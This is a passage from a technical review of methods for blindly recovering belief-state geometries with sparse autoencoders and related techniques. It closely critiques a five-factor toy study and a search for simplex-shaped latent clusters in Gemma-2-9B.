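Different SAE designs add further assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses the region of activation space in which each latent is active. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which switch a latent on when its input passes a threshold, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These designs therefore assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input, assumes that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

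To test the last assumption, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% for nearly all of them.

A mixture with many components would cause the same problem for TopK within a single sequence. Early on, the belief is spread over many components and needs many dimensions. Later it needs about three for a Mess3 component, so no fixed $k$ suits both stages. The five-factor product needs ten dimensions throughout, so a fixed $k$ of at least ten would be appropriate.

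Hindupur and colleagues also designed an alternative called SpaDE. Each of its latents has a landmark, which is a location in activation space. The encoder computes the distances from an activation to the landmarks and turns them into weights that sum to one, most of them zero. In a two-dimensional test, one cluster could not be separated from the others by a straight line. On a score that penalizes both missed points and false alarms, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached at most 0.5 for this cluster, while a SpaDE latent reached the maximum of 1.

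These experiments only covered mutually exclusive concepts, which resemble the components of a mixture late in the context. Bhalla and colleagues show that landmarks cannot separate factors that are present at the same time, because each landmark marks one combination of all the factors. Landmarks therefore suit mixtures but fail on products. For five belief planes with ten landmarks each, a method that can treat the planes separately needs 50 landmarks, but covering every combination takes 100,000.

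### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways SAEs represent curved and multidimensional shapes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the shape and is active at every point on it. In shattering, different latents cover separate patches of the shape. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping patches, so they neither form a small set of axes nor divide the shape cleanly into pieces.

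They prove that capture is possible for a $k$-dimensional shape under several conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ directions that span the shape, the reconstruction error must be small, and an idealized procedure must choose the active latents. The absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must also be less than

$$\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

For a belief plane, this limit is $\tfrac13$. Three latents that point from the centre of a Mess3 triangle to its corners have pairwise cosines of $-\tfrac12$, so a dictionary with this natural arrangement falls outside the guarantee. Capture might still succeed.

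The team tested SAEs on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and flat discs, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of $k$ from 3 to 25. Capture was best near $k=4$, with shattering at lower values and dilution at higher ones. Most of the shapes need two or more directions, so even at $k=4$ an SAE can only approximate a sum of four shapes.

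Each data point in this benchmark is a sum of several parts, as in a product, but most parts are absent, as in a mixture. The benchmark does not reproduce the five-factor process, where every part is always present, or the tied weights of a mixture. The shapes are statistically independent of one another, apart from which four are present.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on activations from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B and examined shapes for quantities such as temperature, colour and date. No design achieved compact capture on average. Explained variance kept rising as they added latents well beyond each shape's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. The latents also differed between SAEs, but the geometry they represented together was much more consistent. A check of whether a blind recovery is stable should therefore compare the recovered shapes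 across training runs instead of the individual latents.

### Grouping latents afterwards

If an SAE spreads a shape over many latents, a second method has to put them back together. Comparing the directions of the latents may not work, because directions that span one plane can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. They set $s_i=1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

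$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active, and the couplings $J_{ij}$ describe the direct link between two latents after allowing for all the others. Couplings are typically positive in capture, negative in shattering, and mixed in dilution. An algorithm then looks for groups of strongly coupled latents, whatever the sign.

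On the artificial data, the couplings gave the clearest groups for $k$ between about 8 and 16, and these groups reproduced the planted shapes without supervision. In Llama, the procedure recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, along with an unfamiliar one related to measurement uncertainty. In a comparison on three known shapes, with three latents each, couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the shapes best, while similarity of directions failed. The comparison was small, and the team used supervised information to select the latents. They regard the whole approach as a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

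For a product process, grouping latents by activity can fail even with the best possible SAE, a weakness that the artificial data would not reveal. Suppose an SAE achieved perfect compact capture of all five factors, with ten latents that are always active. Every $s_i$ would equal 1 on every input, so the activity patterns would contain no information about which latents belong together. Correlations between the sizes of the latents could still help. Grouping by activity has a better chance if the SAE uses three latents per triangle, one pointing to each corner, because at most two of them need to be active at a time.

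Mixtures fit this grouping method better because, late in the context, the latents for one component are active together and those for the others are mostly inactive. Within a component, though, the couplings may still have either sign. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on either kind of belief geometry.

### Dictionaries with blocks

Another option is to build the groups into the dictionary. A group-sparse dictionary divides its latents into blocks and penalizes the length of each block's vector of latents:

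$$\sum_g\|z_g\|_2.$$

This penalty pushes whole blocks toward zero but lets the values within an active block vary freely. Ray and colleagues describe the geometry of mixtures as "sparse dense subspaces", with few active components and many active directions within each. A dictionary with three-dimensional blocks fits this description closely for a large Mess3 mixture late in the context. The block size is still an assumption, and components with different numbers of hidden states would need blocks of different sizes.

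For a product, all five blocks are active on every input, so there are no inactive blocks to detect. The penalty can also be lower for incorrect blocks, for the same reason that the ordinary sparsity penalty was lower for the diagonals of the square. For two identical Mess3 factors after one token, scaled so that each belief is at distance 1 from the centre, the correct blocks have a total penalty of 2. Rotating the two planes into each other by 45 degrees gives blocks that reconstruct the data equally well but have an average total penalty of about 1.76. Group sparsity alone therefore does not solve the problem of identical factors.

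Bhalla and colleagues mention a different kind of block, in which each group of weights is non-negative and sums to one, but leave it for future work. It would suit products of HMMs very well, because a factored belief consists of one set of probabilities for each factor. A Bloch Walk would fit less well, since its disc has no finite set of corners. For a mixture, it would be more appropriate to use a single set of weights over the hidden states of all components, then group the states by component.

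According to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire's summary of its own study, grouping SAE directions afterwards is probably not the most efficient approach. Goodfire is developing new architectures for manifold discovery but gives no details of their design.

### Expected results for each process

Experiments on belief geometries have tested only a few of these cases. A search found only one published blind recovery of a composite process, in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, and that process was a product. Ray and colleagues and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* both used supervised probes. No blind test on a non-ergodic mixture appears to exist.

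The table therefore gives expectations, except in the last column. "Late" means after the context has largely revealed the source.

| Method | Independent factors | Chained factors | Mixture | More components than the network has room for | Blind runs on belief geometries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Finds the total span; separates factors only if their variances differ | Same | Blends the components | Span fills the whole space | Single processes; dimension counts for products |
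| ICA and ISA | Suitable; ISA also groups directions into planes | Independence fails, result uncertain | Independence fails | Standard versions cannot return enough directions | None found |
| Neighbour-distance minimization | Suitable | May merge linked factors | Merges the components | Cannot return overlapping subspaces | None found |
| Isomap and UMAP | Too few close neighbours, no split into factors | Same | May show separate clusters late | Same, if the components stay distinct | None found |
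| Subspace clustering of activations | Fails | Fails | Suitable late | Suitable late if the subspaces differ enough | None found |
| SAE with single directions | Exact recovery needs latents that are almost always active | Same | Better suited late, with several latents per component | Same | Five-factor product, with a grouping step |
| SAE with landmarks | Marks combinations of factors | Same | Suitable late | Suitable late, with enough landmarks | None found |
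| Group-sparse dictionary | Penalty may favour the wrong blocks | Same | Suitable late | Suitable late if the subspaces differ enough | None found |

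## Recovering five factors with sparse autoencoders, then trying a language model

The only published blind recovery of a composite process appears to be by Matthew Levinson, an independent researcher. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026) reports a test on five factors and a search for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google. Simplex supported the work with a scholarship and computing resources.

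### From dictionary directions to corners

The method builds shapes out of SAE latents:

1. Train an SAE on activations from one layer of the network.
2. Sort the directions in its dictionary into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.
3. For each group, keep only the part of every activation that the group contributes.
4. Fit these partial activations with shapes that have more and more corners, and stop where an extra corner no longer helps much.

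Step 2 uses k-subspace clustering, which assigns each direction to the nearest subspace, refits every subspace to its new members, and repeats. The result depends on the starting subspaces, so Levinson picks starting directions one at a time, always taking the one that the earlier choices explain least.

Sorting latents by subspace can group perpendicular directions that belong to the same plane, which comparing angles would miss. But any two directions lie in some plane, so if an SAE used exactly two latents for each belief triangle, every way of pairing them would fit perfectly and the clustering could not identify the right pairs. The method therefore needs the SAE to use at least three latents per plane, more than the geometry requires.

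Step 4 is a form of archetypal analysis, a statistical technique from the 1990s. It looks for a few extreme points $v_1,\dots,v_K$, called archetypes, such that every data point, here a partial activation $a_g$, is a blend of them:

$$a_g\approx b_1v_1+\dots+b_Kv_K,\qquad b_k\ge 0,\qquad b_1+\dots+b_K=1.$$

The weights $b_k$ are the point's barycentric coordinates. In a Mess3 triangle whose archetypes are the three corners, these coordinates are the belief itself, such as $(0.85, 0.075, 0.075)$.

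AANet replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. An encoder turns each point into $K$ weights, and a decoder turns the weights back into a point. Training minimizes the reconstruction error and penalizes weights that are negative or don't add up to one. Because the encoder and decoder are nonlinear, AANet can also fit curved shapes.

An elbow (a bend in the error curve) at $K=3$ is evidence for a two-dimensional shape, but it doesn't show that the shape has three corners, because a flexible decoder can bend a triangle into a disc or a square without losing any information. Ordinary archetypal analysis can't bend the triangle, so its fit to a disc would keep improving as corners were added. The largest triangle inside a disc covers 41% of its area, the largest square 64% and the largest pentagon 76%.

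### The five-factor test

Levinson trained a small transformer on a product of three Mess3 factors and two Bloch Walks. This process had the same 432-token vocabulary as the one used by Shai and colleagues, but different parameters for every factor. The network had three layers and a residual stream of width 128, and it read 16 tokens at a time.

The network predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, against 0.2% for random guessing. If the parameters enter the matrices in the way shown earlier, repeating the previous token is right 6.9% of the time, because every factor tends to repeat its sub-token. The process is so random that no predictor can do better than about 10%. The 7.1% therefore doesn't establish either of Levinson's conclusions, that the network has learned something meaningful and that its learning is still far from saturation. The network may have learned the beliefs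 well or hardly at all, and finding out would require comparing its loss with the optimum.

The TopK SAEs had 256 latents, with $k$ active at a time. The best setting tried was $k=12$, layer 1 and six clusters. Five of these clusters each matched a different factor, and Levinson labelled the sixth as noise. The table gives the held-out $R^2$ of each match, assuming that the factor names follow the order of the listed parameters. Its last column is a baseline calculated from the true beliefs. It measures how well the latest sub-token alone predicts a factor's belief after two tokens.

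| Factor | Parameters | $R^2$ of the matched cluster | $R^2$ from the latest sub-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | $\alpha=0.85$, $x=0.05$ | 0.893 | 0.86 |
| Mess3 | $\alpha=0.90$, $x=0.075$ | 0.719 | 0.94 |
| Mess3 | $\alpha=0.95$, $x=0.10$ | 0.314 | 0.98 |
| Bloch Walk | $\alpha=1.51$, $\beta=3.07$ | 0.551 | 0.77 |
| Bloch Walk | $\alpha=1.99$, $\beta=2.51$ | 0.577 | 0.96 |

The five matches average 0.61. The method recovers one triangle well, another fairly well, the two discs about halfway, and the last triangle hardly at all. That triangle's low score is probably due to the method rather than the network, because this factor's belief depends almost entirely on its latest sub-token, and the trained embeddings of Shai and colleagues stored sub-tokens in a form that a linear map can decode.

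Although the baseline falls somewhat for longer contexts, four of the five clusters score well below it. A cluster that recorded only the current sub-token of its factor, and nothing about earlier ones, could have produced any of those scores. Separating sub-tokens without labels would still be an achievement, since the network receives only integers, but it is easier than recovering a belief geometry. The published scores are not enough to tell which of the two happened.

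Other controls would help too. Levinson reports only how well each cluster predicts its own factor, so the results wouldn't show whether a cluster predicts two factors. Levinson also gives no score for an untrained network or for the full activations, and doesn't compare the clusters with random groups of latents on this process. The six clusters share up to 256 latents, an average of up to about 43 each, and even a random group of that size might predict several factors.

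### How far the answer key guided the result

The published setting is the best of at least 39, and the number of clusters seems to have been chosen as well. The selection used the true beliefs, which inflates the scores for the reasons given in the section on scoring.

It also weakens the claim that the clusters matched the factors without conflicts. If the clusters were meaningless and the factor that each of the six clusters predicted best were random, all five factors would be covered in about 12% of settings. With 39 independent settings, the chance of at least one such match would be 99%. The settings are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but a clean match in a hand-picked setting is weak evidence by itself. The height of the two best scores is stronger evidence.

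The best setting also depended on what one wanted to recover. According to an appendix, the SAE that best recovered the Mess3 component had $k=3$ instead of 12. Someone who didn't already know the components would have no obvious reason to prefer either value.

Levinson states in the main text that the elbow identified the right number of dimensions for each component, but the appendix reports it only for the Mess3 clusters, where it consistently fell at three, the correct number for a triangle. A disc has no corners, and because AANet is flexible, the discs might well have had an elbow at three too. The test would be more informative with a factor that has four hidden states, whose beliefs fill a tetrahedron and should move the elbow to four.

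### Do the factors share directions?

Levinson concludes that the network stores several factors along the same linear directions and calls this entanglement. Shai and colleagues had found nearly perpendicular planes in a very similar network. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Levinson | Shai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | three layers, width 128 | four layers, width 120 |
| Training sequences | 16 tokens | 8 tokens |
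| Parameters | different for every factor | identical within each type of factor |
| Place in the network | layer 1 | output of the last layer |
| Measurement | coloured PCA plots | overlap between subspaces fitted to each factor |

The measurement method is the most likely explanation. Levinson plotted the activations along selected principal components and coloured the points by one factor's sub-token. Every plot that separated one factor's sub-tokens also clearly separated those of at least one other factor. But PCA can mix perpendicular planes whose variances are nearly equal, so the plots would look the same even if the factors occupied such planes.

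Two of the Mess3 factors show how this could work. One factor's triangle was clearest along components 8, 9 and 11, and the other's along components 9, 10 and 11. Although they share two components, together they use four, the number that two perpendicular planes need. The factors' different parameters make equal variances less likely, but the network can rescale its beliefs, and these components rank next to each other, which suggests that the variances were close.

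The layer could still matter, because Shai and colleagues measured angles only at the last layer, and a network might mix factors halfway through its computation. But they also found a factored arrangement in the token embedding, before any layer had acted, so mixing at layer 1 would mean the network separates the factors, then blends them, then separates them again. A lack of space doesn't explain the result either, since five belief planes need only ten of the 128 dimensions.

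The SAE's latents give some evidence of mixing. Levinson shows where two latents from the best cluster are active. One responds near the same corner of all three Mess3 triangles and near the centre of both discs. The factors are independent, so a latent that tracked only one would not favour any corner of the others. This latent therefore responds to combinations of factors. But the cause may be the SAE's sparsity, which can favour such combinations even when the network stores the factors separately. If the dictionary contained many such latents, that would also help explain the middling scores.

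Running the vary-one analysis at every layer of Levinson's network and measuring the overlaps would show whether the apparent sharing is real. Overlaps near zero at layer 1 would mean that PCA caused it, while overlaps well above those of random planes within the occupied dimensions would confirm that it is real. As a cross-check, one could draw the same coloured plots for the network of Shai and colleagues. If they also looked entangled, the plots could not be evidence against perpendicular planes.

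### Thirteen candidates in Gemma-2-9B

For the language model, Levinson used an SAE from the public Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 latents and trained on layer 20. Levinson clustered the latents twice, once into 512 clusters and once into 768, then used AANet on web text to fit each candidate cluster with two to seven corners. Thirteen clusters, with between 4 and 26 latents each, met the geometric criteria. Eleven had an elbow at three corners and two at four.

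To see how often chance produces such candidates, Levinson put random groups of matching sizes through the same screening. Only three of these null clusters passed. If the screening covered equal numbers of real and random groups, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. However, the difference comes partly from the clustering method, which selects latents whose directions lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, while the random groups are not selected this way.

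A triangle in the fitted coordinates may not represent a belief. If one latent were active in recipes, another in contracts and a third in computer code, the group's partial activations would fall near three separate directions, and AANet would fit a triangle with a latent at each corner. Each text would activate only its own latent, so the activations would not represent a belief spread across three possibilities. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, in which latents cover different regions of a shape but position on the shape does not encode a mixture.

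### The barycentric prediction test

Levinson's main test for ruling out tiling is whether position in the fitted shape predicts the model's output better than any single latent does. For each of the 50 tokens whose probabilities vary most across the samples, the test fits a linear regression from the barycentric coordinates to the token's log-probability, and a separate regression from each latent in the cluster. It then compares the $R^2$ of the coordinates with that of the best latent. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction, combines the 50 comparisons.

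The test ran once on samples near the corners and once on samples from the interior of the shape. Five real clusters passed at least one version:

| Cluster | Latents | Share of tokens won near the corners | Share of tokens won in the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 512_229 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0.00 (fail) | 0.84 |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0.00 (fail) | 1.00 |
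| 768_596 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.16 (fail) |

No null cluster passed either version, according to the table's values and the text, but the table's caption lists one as passing in the interior. The caption is probably wrong, since the interior values for all three nulls are zero, but with so few nulls even one pass would matter.

Levinson calls the count of five against zero the central result, but it is weaker than it looks from the p-values, some of which are below $10^{-15}$. They come from treating 50 tokens as separate evidence, although all 50 regressions use the same samples and coordinates. They measure consistency within one cluster, and a test of the difference between real and random clusters should count each cluster as one observation. If five of the 16 clusters were bound to pass and the nulls were as likely to pass as the others, all three nulls would fail 29% of the time. With nine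 nulls, the chance of all of them failing would be just under 5%.

The test was also harder for the nulls, because two of them had 51 and 47 latents, far more than any real candidate. A larger group is more likely to contain a single latent that predicts a token well.

A deeper problem is that tiling can pass this test. In the earlier example of three latents for recipes, contracts and code, suppose that the three kinds of text are equally common and give some token log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3. The barycentric coordinates identify the kind of text, so they predict the value perfectly. A single latent can separate only one kind from the other two, which gives an $R^2$ of at most 0.75. The coordinates predict better even though nothing is being mixed, because three coordinates that sum to one contain two free numbers and a latent contains only one.

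Cluster 768_596 closely resembles this example. Near each of its three corners, a different latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activation. The coordinates predict better than the best latent near the corners but much worse in the interior, where their average $R^2$ is about zero, compared with 0.093 for the best latent. In a real mixture, the coordinates should also predict well in the interior.

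In cluster 512_229, one latent supplies almost all the activation at two of the three corners, so the partial activations there point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in length. AANet's encoder is nonlinear, so its coordinates may capture a curved relation between this latent and the output that a linear fit would miss. This could give the coordinates an advantage even if there are not three distinct states.

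Clusters 512_181 and 512_504 are harder to dismiss. For 512_181, the average $R^2$ in the interior is 0.235 for the coordinates and 0.160 for the best latent. For 512_504, the corresponding values are 0.441 and 0.307. Levinson admits that 512_181, with its 26 latents, might combine several overlapping distinctions instead of encoding one belief.

A fairer test would compare the coordinates with the best pair of latents, or with a label for the nearest corner. If the exact position predicts more than the nearest corner does, it carries graded information, as a belief should. The test could also use probabilities, which are linear in a true belief state, instead of log-probabilities.

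### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also tested whether moving the activations towards a corner changes the text in the expected way. This test requires a description of each corner, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from sample texts in 20 separate rounds. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged whether new texts fitted the descriptions. Five of the 13 real clusters had too few recognizable corners to qualify.

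For the other eight, the experiment pushed the activation towards a target corner, had Gemma continue the text, and used Qwen to judge whether the continuation matched the target. The push came in three strengths and acted on a single position, on the first few generated tokens, or on the whole continuation.

The eight clusters scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the three nulls between 0.150 and 0.358. The best null scored higher than all but one of the real clusters, so the scores do not separate real clusters from random ones. The definition of the score is also unclear. The main text describes an average over all strengths and durations, but the results list a best strength and duration for each cluster, and the appendix describes the score as the best combination. If it is the best of nine combinations, the scores of both real and null clusters are too high.

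Only cluster 768_596 scored above all the nulls, and Levinson emphasizes that prediction and steering agree only there. They could not have agreed on any other cluster, because the other four that passed the prediction test did not qualify for steering. If the scores of the eight steered clusters were pure chance, 768_596 would have ranked first one time in eight.

Levinson interprets the corners of 768_596 as third-person, first-person and second-person writing. Automated descriptions of the three dominant latents mention programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases, which fit that interpretation only loosely. The judge's accuracy on the second-person corner was only 0.069 even in unaltered text, although 78% of the samples near any corner were near this one. Levinson calls the second-person corner a phantom vertex and locates the causal effect on the line between the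 other two. But a shape with only two real corners is a line segment, and the method excludes line segments from the outset.

In a further check, the model's next-token forecasts differed more between corners than within them for every real cluster, but also for every null.

### What the synthetic test says about the Gemma clusters

The five-factor experiment shows that the pipeline can group latents by factor, at least roughly and in a favourable setting, so its output in a language model is worth taking seriously as a list of candidates. We can't infer from the experiment how many of the 13 candidates are real, because it didn't measure a false discovery rate and its settings were chosen using the known factors. Gemma has no known factors to use in this way, and the toy result doesn't support the choice of 512 or 768 clusters.

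The two experiments also rely on different evidence. The evidence is the fit to known beliefs in the toy network, and the barycentric test and steering scores in Gemma. Levinson reports neither of the Gemma measures for the toy network, where running them would take little work and be informative. The true triangles should pass the barycentric test, and latents that merely tile a shape should fail it. Steering could be graded exactly, since the correct forecast after every change of belief is known.

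The toy process may also be a poor test of how well the method works on language models. All five of its factors are active at every token, whereas a language model's features are active only in some text, like the components of a mixture, and probably share dimensions. Levinson did not test a mixture or a network with too few dimensions to represent each factor separately, and examined only one layer of one language model. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary and calls for datasets of natural text in which the position on a simplex is known.

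No replication or direct successor appears to have been published by October 2026. Two later studies offer something close to the missing datasets, although both use supervised probes. In the 400,000 short documents of *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, every token has one of eight known hidden states and a correct belief. An observer with full knowledge of the process identified the state 76% of the time, and a probe on the student network identified it 58% of the time. An unsupervised method could be graded on this network. AANet would have to fit at least eight corners, one more than in the Gemma search.

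*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* provides test cases in existing language models where the belief geometry is already known. The models were prompted with 20,000 tokens from an HMM, written as letters. After enough of the sequence, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Forecasts stayed about as accurate when the activations in the probe's subspace were changed to match a known belief, but became much worse when an unrelated belief was substituted. Each case involves a single process, so these cases would test whether a blind method can find one belief geometry among everything else a language model represents, but not whether it can separate several.

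Even that could be difficult. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* reports that the belief simplex recovered from a pretrained model looks noisy even when the probe's $R^2$ is high. A probe can average out much of this noise because it is fitted to a known target, but a method that searches for extreme points is especially sensitive to outliers.
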